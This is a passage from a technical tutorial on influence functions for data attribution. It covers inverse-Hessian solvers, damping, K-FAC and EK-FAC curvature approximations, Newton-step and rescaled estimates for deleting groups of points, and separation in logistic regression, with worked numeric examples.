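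Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, turn this into a rule for choosing the batch size. The batch should contain at least C times the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, where C is a constant such as 2. In the example this gives 2 × 100/1 = 200. Hessian-vector products with random vectors provide estimates of both quantities, so the solver does not need tuning by trial and error. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, they recommend batches of 100 images and 150 steps. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they recommend batches of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and 2,000 steps. These figures assume heavy damping, and weaker damping requires proportionally more steps.

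Running more steps doesn't remove the sampling noise, but larger batches reduce it. Averaging several runs also helps, though it can't fully replace a large enough batch. In Klochkov and Liu's test on ResNet-18, the average of ten runs with batches of 10 converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, although both used the same amount of data.

### The 2017 check on handwritten digits

In 2017, Koh and Liang compared both solvers with refits. They fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to 55,000 images of the ten handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test dataset. The model had 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten digits. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that image's loss. They then refitted the model without each of these training images in turn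 and recorded the change in the test image's loss.

The estimates from conjugate gradients closely matched the 500 actual changes. The stochastic estimates, which used ten runs of 5,000 steps with one image per step, were also accurate. They required 50,000 single-image products, fewer than the 55,000 in a single step of conjugate gradients. One run was enough to identify the most influential images, though with more noise.

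The check shows that both solvers work on a penalized convex model, the case where the theory applies best. A model of this size doesn't strictly need them, since its full Hessian would fill only half a gigabyte. Koh and Liang selected the images by estimated influence, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the estimate missed other influential images.

### Damping

Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of H by the corresponding eigenvalue μ. When μ is close to zero, this magnifies any error in the gradient or the solver. Damping adds δI to H, so the divisor becomes μ + δ. This leaves a fraction μ/(μ + δ) of the original contribution, which is close to 1 when μ is much larger than δ and close to 0 when μ is much smaller.

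Suppose again that H has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and that the gradient of the quantity of interest has a component of 1 along each eigenvector. Observation A has gradient components (10, 1), and observation B has (60, −1). Without damping, deleting A changes the quantity by 10/100 + 1/1 = 1.1, and deleting B changes it by 60/100 − 1/1 = −0.4. Damping changes these estimates as follows:

| Damping δ | Deleting A | Deleting B |
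|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

At δ = 1, the estimate for A shrinks by almost half and the estimate for B changes sign. At δ = 10, B appears more influential than A. As δ grows further, (H + δI)⁻¹ approaches I/δ, and the estimates become proportional to plain dot products between gradients, which do not account for curvature.

Damping the solve amounts to estimating a refit with an extra penalty of (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² for moving away from the original parameters. An L2 penalty in the original fit, however, is part of the loss, so its curvature belongs in H and introduces no bias.

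Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that stopping the stochastic series after J terms acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(αJ). In the two-eigenvalue example with α = 0.009, 100 terms recover only 60% of the contribution from the weaker direction. Under the approximation, the extra damping is 1.1, which would leave 47% of that contribution.

These weak directions can matter a great deal. On two image datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the estimates predicted retraining less well when the solution was restricted to directions of high curvature. As an interpretation of why weak directions matter in language models, Klochkov and Liu suggest that high-curvature directions may reflect general features such as sentence structure, while weaker ones carry more specific content. They tested this with ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. Including the inverse Hessian made unrelated sentences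 look less alike than they did under plain gradient similarity, so the paraphrases stood out more.

A convex model with an L2 penalty usually needs no damping, because the penalty already keeps the Hessian's eigenvalues away from zero. If an unpenalized likelihood has a singular Hessian because the data can't identify some parameter, damping hides that problem without solving it. For neural networks there is no standard value. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising the damping from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled one measure of accuracy for estimates computed by conjugate gradients. The best settings varied between datasets and models. Testing each candidate by retraining can take hundreds of fits, so they also developed a way to choose the damping without retraining.

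The damping values in use differ widely. Klochkov and Liu use 5 in their recommendations, while *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses 10⁻¹² with a different approximation to the curvature. Both values are hard to interpret without the eigenvalues they are added to. A useful report therefore gives the damping relative to the mean or largest eigenvalue and states whether the loss is a sum or an average, since a damping of δ on an average corresponds to nδ on a sum. It should also repeat the analysis with ten times more and ten times less damping. If an observation's estimated effect changes sign, as B's does in the table, the data alone don't determine the answer, and a refit is worth the extra computation.

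Damping can also make matters worse if H has negative eigenvalues. With δ = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.99 becomes 0.01, so the solver multiplies that component by 100. To be safe, δ would have to be well above the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, and that much damping may suppress most of the useful directions.

### Replacing the Hessian with something easier to invert

The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids negative eigenvalues altogether. Write uᵢ for the model's outputs on observation i (in a classifier, the scores before they become probabilities), Jᵢ for the derivatives of these outputs with respect to the parameters, and Mᵢ for the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then the Hessian of the unpenalized loss is

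H = Σᵢ JᵢᵀMᵢJᵢ + Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂uᵢₖ) ∇²uᵢₖ.

The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps only the first sum. It omits the second, which contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. In logistic regression the output θᵀx is linear in θ, so the second sum is zero. In the curved regression of the previous section, G keeps f′² and omits (y − f)f″, which makes it equal to the Fisher information. G also equals the Fisher information for the usual classification losses. The second sum is small if the model fits almost every observation closely, because ∂ℓᵢ/∂uᵢₖ is then near zero.

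For a large network, G is still too big to invert directly. The next simplification keeps a separate block for each layer and sets everything between layers to zero, so it ignores how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another. Granziol and Juarev tested this on the true Hessian by multiplying it by random vectors, with and without the terms between layers. The relative error was 0.94 for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.21 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code, where 1 means the error is as large as the product itself. But they didn't compute influence estimates, and random vectors may behave differently from the gradients that influence estimates use.

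Even one layer's block can be too large, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and its block has 10¹² entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, approximates the block with two much smaller matrices. If a is the vector of inputs to the layer and d is the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢdⱼ. The block consists of averages of products such as aᵢdⱼaₖdₗ, multiplied by n. K-FAC replaces each of these averages with the average of aᵢaₖ times the average of dⱼdₗ. This leaves two matrices of a million entries each, which can be inverted separately.

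K-FAC ignores the association between a layer's inputs and its output gradients. For example, suppose a single weight has input a and output gradient d, and a² is 1 for one observation and 9 for another. The average of a²d² is 9 if the corresponding values of d² are 9 and 1, but 41 if they are 1 and 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of d², so it gives 5 × 5 = 25 in both cases.

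Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared component of the gradients in that direction. With a single weight, this gives the correct value of 9 or 41. With many weights, the eigenvectors may point in the wrong directions, and EK-FAC discards any curvature that links one eigenvector to another. The correction takes one more pass over the training data.

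### What each approximation costs in accuracy

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured the effect of each simplification in networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and varied the depth, width and length of training. For each setting, they retrained 5,000 models, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. They scored the predictions by their rank correlation with the actual results across the halves. To measure the error of an approximation Ĥ, they computed how far HĤ⁻¹v was from v for training gradients v.

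More accurate curvature generally gave better scores. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix scored highest, followed by treating layers separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table breaks the difference between the full Hessian and K-FAC into steps for the eight-layer networks. In each cell, the first number is the step's share of the added error, and the second is its share of the fall in the score. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

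| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

The steps that add the most error don't always reduce the score the most. After 10 epochs, the Gauss-Newton substitution added only 4% of the error but accounted for 72% of the fall in the score. The network still fitted many images badly, so the sum that the substitution discards was large. After 1,000 epochs, the substitution had little effect on the score, and separating the layers accounted for the largest share of the fall. The total fall was smaller by then because the methods' scores had moved closer together.

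Instead of damping, Hong and colleagues ignored every direction whose eigenvalue was smaller than 10⁻⁴ in absolute value. They didn't test other cutoffs, so it's unclear how much the breakdown depends on the treatment of weak directions. Their networks were tiny by current standards, and none was a transformer, the architecture that language models use.

### Better solvers since 2025

EK-FAC is fast but has a fixed error, while the stochastic series can become as accurate as one likes but converges slowly. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combined them in a method called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC solution s₀ and repeatedly corrects it:

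sₜ = sₜ₋₁ − α(P + δI)⁻¹[(G̃ₜ + δI)sₜ₋₁ − v],

where P is the EK-FAC matrix and G̃ₜ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from a random batch. The square bracket measures how far the current solution is from satisfying the equation. Multiplying it by (P + δI)⁻¹ enlarges the correction in directions of low curvature, so these no longer lag far behind the others. In their tests ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a single step size worked in all four settings where they compared it with the plain series. The plain series needed step sizes between 0.01 and 1, depending on the dataset.

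ASTRA's gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional image network, where EK-FAC makes further simplifying assumptions. After averaging over models trained with different random seeds, the rank correlation with retraining rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. Both methods need the same EK-FAC matrix, so the only extra computation for ASTRA was a few hundred steps per query.

Whether the eigenvalue correction justifies its extra pass may depend on the task. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-style language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They checked whether influence estimates ranked those sentences highly. K-FAC was the most consistent of their three main methods, and ignoring curvature was the least reliable, but they saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue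 correction. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' findings, because finding relevant sentences is a different task from predicting the result of retraining.

Other recent work makes the existing approximations more efficient to run. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a layer's gradient is built from its inputs and output gradients. For short sequences in wide layers, these two factors take up less space than the full gradient, and the library can compute exact dot products from them. It estimates the resources each form needs and selects the more efficient one for each layer and operation. On average it ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs. *Bergson* (2026), another open-source library, also supports K-FAC and EK-FAC.

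Sampling can avoid the inverse altogether. Kreer and colleagues draw random parameter values around θ̂ and compute the covariance, described in the previous section, between the quantity of interest and each observation's loss. They report accuracy comparable to the best influence-function methods. Because sampling doesn't require fitting a curvature matrix first, they recommend it particularly for a small number of detailed queries on a large model.

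## Removing many points: Newton steps and leverage corrections

The influence estimate for deleting a set of points does not account for the loss of their contribution to the curvature of the log-likelihood. This hardly matters for one ordinary point among thousands, but it can make the estimate several times too small for a large group or a single unusual point.

### The Newton-step estimate

Let T be the set of deleted points, g_T the sum of their gradients at θ̂, and H_T the sum of their Hessians. The gradient of the full loss is zero at θ̂, so the loss on the remaining data has gradient −g_T there. Its Hessian is H − H_T, which still includes any penalty. Newton's method approximates a loss by the parabola with the same gradient and Hessian, then moves to the bottom of that parabola. One step from θ̂ gives the Newton-step estimate:

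shift ≈ (H − H_T)⁻¹g_T.

The influence estimate is H⁻¹g_T, so it differs from the Newton step only in which Hessian it uses. If the loss is quadratic, as in least squares, the quadratic approximation equals the loss, and the Newton step gives the refitted estimate exactly.

The five-point regression from earlier shows how large the difference can be. Four points lie at (1, 1) and one at (4, 0), the fitted slope is 0.2, and H is 20. The last point has gradient 3.2, so the influence estimate for deleting it is 3.2/20 = 0.16. But the other four points lie on y = x, so the refitted slope is 1, a change of 0.8. Deleting the point removes 16 of the 20 units of curvature, and dividing 3.2 by the remaining 4 gives the correct change of 0.8.

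The point's leverage is its share of the curvature in its own direction, here 16/20 = 0.8. Dividing the influence estimate, 0.16, by one minus the leverage, 0.2, also gives the true change of 0.8.

The same correction works with several parameters. In linear and logistic regression, a point contributes c x xᵀ to the Hessian, where c is 1 for least squares with noise variance 1 and σ(θ̂ᵀx)σ(−θ̂ᵀx) for logistic regression. Its leverage is h = c xᵀH⁻¹x. The Sherman–Morrison formula, an identity for inverting a matrix after this kind of change, gives

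(H − c x xᵀ)⁻¹x = H⁻¹x / (1 − h).

The point's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector x, so the Newton-step estimate for deleting that point is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. This is why Cook could compute the exact effect of deleting a point from a least-squares fit without refitting the regression.

Without a penalty, the leverages of all n points sum to the number of parameters, d, so the average leverage is d/n. The typical correction is about 1% with 100 observations per parameter, but it doubles the estimated change when there are only two. A penalty lowers every leverage because it increases the total curvature without increasing any point's contribution.

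When the loss isn't quadratic, the Newton step leaves some error. For the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, described by its log-odds, each toss has leverage 0.1:

| Deleted tosses | Influence | Newton step | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | −0.143 | −0.159 | −0.154 |
| Three heads | −0.429 | −0.612 | −0.560 |
| One tail | +0.333 | +0.370 | +0.405 |

The Newton step is closer each time. It overshoots for heads and falls short for tails because it uses only the curvature at the start, and the curvature changes as the log-odds move.

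### How influence estimates do on real groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the influence estimate on groups large enough that removing them could make it inaccurate. They fitted penalised logistic regressions to five datasets covering hospital readmissions, spam, images and medical text. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups (fewer for the handwritten digits), each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points, and refitted the model without each group.

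They chose most of the groups to be difficult. Some contained points with similar features or similar gradients, and others contained points from a single class. Many consisted of points that all pushed the loss on one test example in the same direction. Random groups served as a comparison.

The estimates were often far from the true values, but they ranked the groups nearly correctly. Rank correlations with the refits were between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and three quantities: the prediction for a test point, the loss on that point, and the loss on the deleted points. The estimates also tended to have the right sign but to be too small.

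The one exception to this underestimation was groups whose deletion should lower the test loss. Because the test loss is convex, a straight-line extrapolation always puts it too low. This error adds to the underestimate when the loss rises, but it exaggerates the change when the loss falls and can then outweigh the effect of the missing curvature.

The pattern also held for groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, Koh and colleagues estimated the effect of deleting each worker's examples. The rank correlation between these estimates and the effects found by refitting was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. The estimates were therefore useful for ranking workers by influence, even where their magnitudes were wrong. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

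### Where the error comes from

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues split the error into two parts:

refit − influence = (refit − Newton step) + (Newton step − influence).

The first part comes from the change in the Hessian as the parameters move. It is zero for a quadratic loss, and their bound on it falls as the inverse cube of the smallest curvature, including the penalty's contribution. This part was very small on most of their datasets and largest on the hospital data, so the second part accounted for most of the error. The second part comes from the curvature that the deleted points contributed and from any curvature in the quantity of interest, and it can be computed without refitting the model.

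Up to third-order terms, the influence estimate of the change in loss on the deleted points is too low. Removing curvature can only enlarge the inverse Hessian, so g_Tᵀ(H − H_T)⁻¹g_T is never smaller than g_TᵀH⁻¹g_T.

The direction is also predictable if the deleted points are k identical copies, each with leverage h, and the quantity of interest is a linear prediction. The copies share a direction, so their leverages add up:

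Newton-step estimate = influence estimate / (1 − kh).

For three heads this gives −0.429/0.7 = −0.612, as in the table. But the factor 1/(1 − kh) can be close to 1 for one group and very large for another, so influence estimates can even rank groups in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues built such a case by placing repeated points on two perpendicular axes and varying their distances from the origin. In this case, the influence and Newton-step estimates barely correlated.

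Mixing points with different leverages can even reverse the sign. Suppose a model estimates two separate averages, and the quantity of interest is their sum. The first average is 3, over ten observations, one of which is 0. The second is 0.5, over two observations, 0 and 1. Now delete the 0 from the first group and the 1 from the second:

- influence: 3/10 − 0.5/2 = +0.05
- refit: 3/9 − 0.5/1 = −0.167

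The influence estimate is nearly right for the change in the first average but only half the true size for the second, which was based on just two observations. Because the first average rises and the second falls, the estimate misses more of the fall than of the rise, and the estimated total change is positive.

Koh and colleagues found opposite signs in a simulated classification problem with 120 points and 60 features. They searched for pairs of points where the two estimated shifts differed most in direction, then constructed a test point to expose the difference. Their example shows that the failure can happen, but not that it is common. Their theory also largely fails to explain the good rankings on real data, because its bounds on the underestimation are very loose at the weak penalties they used.

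### Adding points

The bias reverses when points are added. The new points add their own curvature, H_T, so the Newton-step estimate is −(H + H_T)⁻¹g_T, while the influence estimate still uses the inverse of the smaller H. Koh and colleagues note that the influence estimate therefore tends to overstate the effect of adding a group, which matters for anyone using it to predict the damage from poisoned data.

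The five-point example shows this if we start with only the four points at (1, 1), which give a slope of 1 and H = 4. The point (4, 0) has gradient 16 at that slope, so the influence estimate for adding it is −16/4 = −4, which would make the slope −3. The Newton step gives −16/20 = −0.8, and refitting confirms that the slope falls to 0.2. The influence estimate is therefore five times too large for adding this point, although it is five times too small for deleting it.

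### Rescaled influence functions

The Newton step needs a new Hessian for every set, and its estimates for single points don't add up to its estimate for the group. In linear and logistic regression, a cheaper compromise is available. Write each deleted point's gradient as gᵢ = rᵢxᵢ, where rᵢ is a number. Then the estimated shift is always a weighted sum of the vectors H⁻¹xᵢ, and only the weights aᵢ differ:

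- influence: aᵢ = rᵢ
- rescaled influence: aᵢ = rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)
- Newton step: a = (I − K)⁻¹r, where K is a k × k matrix with entries Kᵢⱼ = cᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ

The diagonal of K contains the leverages, and the other entries measure how much the deleted points overlap. The influence estimate replaces K with zero, while the rescaled estimate keeps only the diagonal.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) introduced the middle version, defined in general as the sum of the Newton-step estimates for deleting each point separately. Like the ordinary influence estimate, it gives each point a single score for a linear quantity of interest. The estimate for any group is the sum of its points' scores, which makes it easy to search for influential sets. Computing the leverages takes one product with H⁻¹ per point and no further inversion, and the added running time was negligible in the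 paper's experiments. The shortcut extends to other models in which each point contributes a low-rank matrix to the Hessian.

The experiments used logistic regression with a mild penalty on five classification tasks with images, text and audio. The number of parameters was close to the number of observations in some tasks and exceeded it in one, which had 2,048 features and 1,800 images. Each deletion removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, in random or structured groups. Rescaling improved accuracy on every dataset, and the results mostly agreed with the Newton step.

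On 40,000 film reviews with 512 features, rescaling made little difference. It mattered more with fewer reviews, because the leverages were higher. It mattered less with a stronger penalty, which brought the rescaled and unrescaled estimates closer together. The rescaled estimates still had visible errors on the audio data and on the smallest samples of reviews.

These results help explain the good rankings that Koh and colleagues found. If most points have similar leverages, rescaling multiplies their estimates by nearly the same factor, greater than 1, so the unscaled estimates are too small but in the right order. If leverages differ between groups, the order can change. This happened in a cat-versus-dog classification task, where influence estimates misordered the groups while rescaled estimates remained accurate.

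The rescaled estimate still doesn't account for the overlap between deleted points. For three heads it gives 3 × (−0.159) = −0.476, which is closer than −0.429 to the refit value of −0.560 but still far from it. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound its distance from the Newton step when the losses are convex, no single point dominates the curvature in any direction, and different points overlap little. For linear regression with independent Gaussian features, and n larger than d by a constant factor, they argue informally that the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step if k is much smaller than n/√d. With 10,000 observations and 2,500 parameters, n/√d is 200. Near-duplicates violate the overlap condition, so removing them requires the full Newton step.

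### Error rates for random and worst-case sets

How fast do the errors grow with k and d? Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, answer this for an idealised logistic regression. They assume that

- the n observations are independent, with standard Gaussian features
- the best parameters for the whole population have a length that neither grows nor shrinks with n
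- k and d are both much smaller than √n

The labels don't have to follow the logistic model. The proofs use no penalty, though the researchers expect the same rates with a moderate one. The rates hold with high probability over the data and omit constants and powers of log n:

| Distance between estimates | Average over random sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and refit | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
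| Influence and Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

When d is much larger than k, the influence estimate's error is about d√(kd)/n² in both columns and the Newton step's is about kd/n², a ratio of √(d/k). With 400 parameters and four deleted points, the Newton step's error should be roughly a tenth of the influence estimate's, ignoring the omitted factors.

The rates for random sets are easier to interpret as fractions of the shift itself, which is about √(kd)/n. The relative error of the influence estimate is about k/n + d/n, where k/n is the share of the data deleted and d/n is the average leverage. The relative error of the Newton step is √(kd)/n, the geometric mean of these two terms. The two rates coincide only when k and d are similar, so the Newton step also has a clear advantage when k is much larger than d.

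That second advantage disappears for the worst sets. Once k exceeds d by enough, both errors are of order k²/n², so the Newton step no longer has a better rate.

Rescaling closes most of the gap. For the worst-case sets, the rescaled estimate is within (k² + kd)/n² of the Newton step, which is no more than the Newton step's own error rate. For large random sets, an error remains because deleting a random share k/n of the data lowers the curvature by about that share in every direction. Multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k) corrects this and gives the doubly rescaled influence estimate. In tests that deleted random points from 65,536 simulated observations with 512 features and from film-review data, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were both much more accurate than the ordinary and singly rescaled influence estimates, especially for large deletions.

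Earlier error bounds couldn't be used to explain these differences. They required the curvature of the loss to stay above a fixed positive value, but the curvature of the logistic loss approaches zero as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty of strength λ formally meets this requirement but introduces a factor of 1/λ³ into the bound. With a penalty of the size that usually predicts best, the older bounds increase with n, so they are useless for large datasets.

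Rubinstein and Hopkins need the loss to behave well only near the Newton step. If the Hessian stayed constant along the step, the gradient would be zero at the endpoint, but the Hessian changes, so a gradient of size C remains. If the curvature is at least m everywhere within some radius of the endpoint, and that radius is larger than C/m, then a minimum lies within C/m of the endpoint. This minimum is the refit if the loss is convex, but otherwise it's only a local minimum.

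Requiring k and d to be well below √n excludes many cases of interest, including most datasets in the 2025 experiments. The researchers conjecture that the rates for random sets hold until k or d is a constant fraction of n. For the worst sets, they expect the Newton step to have an additional error of k²d√d/n³, because an adversary could choose deletions that move the parameters directly towards one of the remaining points.

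### Second-order and interaction terms

Another way to improve the influence estimate is to add the next term of a series. Writing A = H⁻¹H_T for the deleted share of the curvature, the Newton-step estimate expands to

(I − A)⁻¹H⁻¹g_T = H⁻¹g_T + AH⁻¹g_T + A²H⁻¹g_T + …

The influence estimate is the first term. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive a two-term version. They keep the total weight of the data constant. If the group makes up a share q of the data, their estimate in the notation used here is

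shift ≈ [(1 − 2q)I + A]H⁻¹g_T / (1 − q)².

The derivation ignores third derivatives of the loss, so the formula approximates the Newton step instead of improving on it. The two agree exactly if the group supplies the same share q of the curvature in every direction, but they can differ greatly otherwise. For the point (4, 0), which is 20% of the data but supplies 80% of the curvature, the formula gives 0.35, but the true change is 0.8.

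Basu and colleagues estimate that the second-order term requires one extra Hessian-vector product. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the term raised the correlation with refitting by more than 40% in almost every test that deleted over 36% of the data at random, but made little difference for small random groups. For groups of images from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. On a neural network with two hidden layers, the estimates did not correlate significantly with retraining, with or without the second-order term.

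Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the other source of error, the curvature of the quantity of interest φ. They keep the influence estimate of the parameter shift, s = H⁻¹g_T, and expand φ to second order:

change in φ ≈ ∇φᵀs + ½sᵀH_φs,

where H_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. Since s is a sum over the deleted points, the last term is a sum over pairs of points. For k near-duplicates, the first term grows in proportion to k and the second in proportion to k². When φ is a loss to be minimised, the second term reduces the benefit the formula predicts from deleting many harmful points of the same kind.

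For additions, the first term changes sign and the second stays the same. Helpful points then raise the estimate, while similarity between points lowers it. In logistic regression, two points with similar features have a positive interaction if their labels match and a negative one if they differ. A second example of the same kind therefore adds less than the first, while two examples with similar features but different labels add more together than they would separately.

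Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with refitting on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They deliberately used groups of similar points. The interaction term improved the rank correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. The size of the gain may be partly due to their choice of average test loss as the quantity of interest. A well-fitted model is already near the minimum of that loss, where the gradient is small and the curvature accounts for much of the change.

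The term from Basu and colleagues was unstable in the same tests. Adding it to the interaction-aware estimate either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the parameters of a neural network, which need not change smoothly as the training points are reweighted. They did not compare their estimate with the Newton step or with rescaled influence.

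The pairwise term also helped in choosing training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. The average score was 66.9 with the pairwise term, 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with summed influence estimates, which tend to select many examples of the same kind.

The interaction term doesn't correct for leverage. In the five-point regression, the quantity of interest is the slope, which is linear in the parameters, so H_φ is zero and the estimate stays at 0.16. When φ is nonlinear, Koh and colleagues suggest instead adding the estimated shift to θ̂ and evaluating φ at the result. This includes all of φ's curvature and works with any estimate of the shift, but it requires evaluating φ again for each group and doesn't split the effect into pairwise contributions.

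### When parameters grow with the data

In classical theory, n grows while d stays fixed. Leverages then shrink towards zero, and the influence estimate for a single deletion becomes accurate. If d grows in proportion to n, leverages don't vanish, so the error persists as n grows.

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) studies this case for linear models with Gaussian features, a smooth convex loss and an L2 penalty. Deleting point i shifts the estimate by the inverse Hessian of the other points times point i's gradient at the original fit, up to a small remainder. This is the Newton-step formula, except that the Hessian is evaluated at the refitted parameters. The remainder shrinks relative to the shift like 1/√n, up to powers of log n. So for single deletions, using the Hessian of the remaining data keeps the estimate accurate even with very many parameters.

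In this setting, a point's effect depends on all the other training points as well as its own features and label. But Cui shows that the distribution of effects across the training set settles into a fixed shape, which can be computed by solving a set of equations. In a simulated logistic regression with two observations per parameter, most points had low or moderate influence and a few had much more. Average influence was highest near the boundary between the two classes and fell with distance. At any distance, misclassified points had more influence than correctly classified ones.

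For least squares, the calculation suggests that the spread of influences is proportional to the model's mean squared test error, so more accurate models tend to depend less on individual points. Influential points lay in similar places in experiments with handwritten digits and chest X-rays, though these experiments measured the effect of adding synthetic points. Cui leaves the removal of groups as an open problem because the deleted points can depend on one another in complicated ways.

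### Choosing an estimate

In linear and logistic regression, a good first check is to add up the leverages of the removed points. If the total s is below 1, the influence and Newton-step estimates differ by at most a fraction s/(1 − s) of the influence estimate, with distances weighted by the curvature H. For s = 0.1 this is about 11%, so the influence estimate is usually good enough, except for quantities in which large positive and negative effects nearly cancel, as in the example of the two averages.

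If s is larger, the choice depends on how many sets need checking:

- For ranking points or comparing many sets, use rescaled influence. If the sets are large and random, multiply it by n/(n − k).
- For one set, or a few finalists from a search, use the Newton step. With fewer deleted points than parameters, solving the k × k system above takes less computation than factorizing a new Hessian.
- For near-duplicates, use the Newton step even if each point's own leverage is small.

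If the quantity of interest is strongly curved, as a test loss often is, it is better to evaluate it at the shifted parameters than to multiply the shift by the quantity's gradient.

A second Newton step, starting from the result of the first, provides a check on the remaining error. If the second step is small compared with the first, the estimate is probably good. If not, more steps can be taken until they become negligible. For a strictly convex loss, this gives the refit itself, usually much faster than fitting from scratch because the iteration starts from θ̂.

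## Where the approximation fails in ordinary likelihood models

The implicit function theorem guarantees a smooth path for the estimate only while the weights stay close to 1. Deleting an observation lowers its weight from 1 to 0, and the theorem's conditions can fail along the way even if they hold at the start. This can happen in very small datasets and in models with a single parameter.

### Deletions that leave no finite estimate

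Suppose we have 20 observations with one feature x, equal to 1 or −1, and a label y, also 1 or −1. The label agrees with the feature in 18 of them and disagrees in two. A logistic regression without an intercept has a single coefficient, estimated at ln(18/2) = ln 9 = 2.20, so the model gives an agreeing label a probability of 0.9. Each disagreeing point has a gradient of 0.9, and H is 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8. Deleting the disagreeing points changes the coefficient as follows:

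| Disagreeing points deleted | Influence | Newton step | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.89 |
| Both | 3.20 | 3.31 | infinite |

In an intercept-only logistic model fitted to 18 positive and 2 negative examples, deleting one negative example shifts the estimate of the intercept θ by 0.69. The influence function gives a shift of 0.50, and a single Newton step gives 0.53. Deleting both negative examples leaves no finite estimate, because the loss on the remaining 18 points, 18 log(1 + e^(−θ)), keeps falling as θ grows, but both approximations still give a finite shift.

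Statisticians call such data separated. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states the condition as the existence of a vector b such that yᵢxᵢᵀb > 0 for every observation. In quasi-complete separation, some points lie exactly on the boundary and the rest lie on the correct side. Each observation adds a condition on b, so deleting observations can create separation and adding them can end it, but not the reverse.

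Separation is most common in small samples. In 10,000 simulations, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of datasets with 49 observations, 3% of those with 98, and none with 490. Even a large sample can be separated if all members of a rare category have the same label. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a probit regression with about 5.5 million observations and 37 features.

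The Hessian at the original fit gives little warning of separation, since the two deleted points in the example supply only 10% of the curvature. Additional Newton steps make the problem clearer. After one deletion, successive steps are 0.53, 0.16 and 0.01, and the estimate soon converges to the refit. After both deletions, the steps are 1.11, 1.04 and 1.01 and never fall below 1, so the estimate does not converge. A linear program can also detect separation before any fitting by searching for the vector b.

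If only some coefficients are infinite, the others may still be usable. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) explains that under quasi-complete separation, the unaffected coefficients can be estimated after dropping the separated observations. Predictions can also converge when the coefficients diverge. In the example, the probability of an agreeing label tends to 1, and the influence estimate for that probability is 0.99. However, a fitted probability of 1 rules out labels that a larger sample might well contain.

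A penalty makes the refit finite, but the result then depends heavily on the penalty's strength. With a penalty of (λ/2)θ², deleting both disagreeing points gives:

| λ | Original fit | Influence | Newton step | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 2.95 | 3.04 | 3.83 |
| 0.01 | 2.19 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 5.74 |

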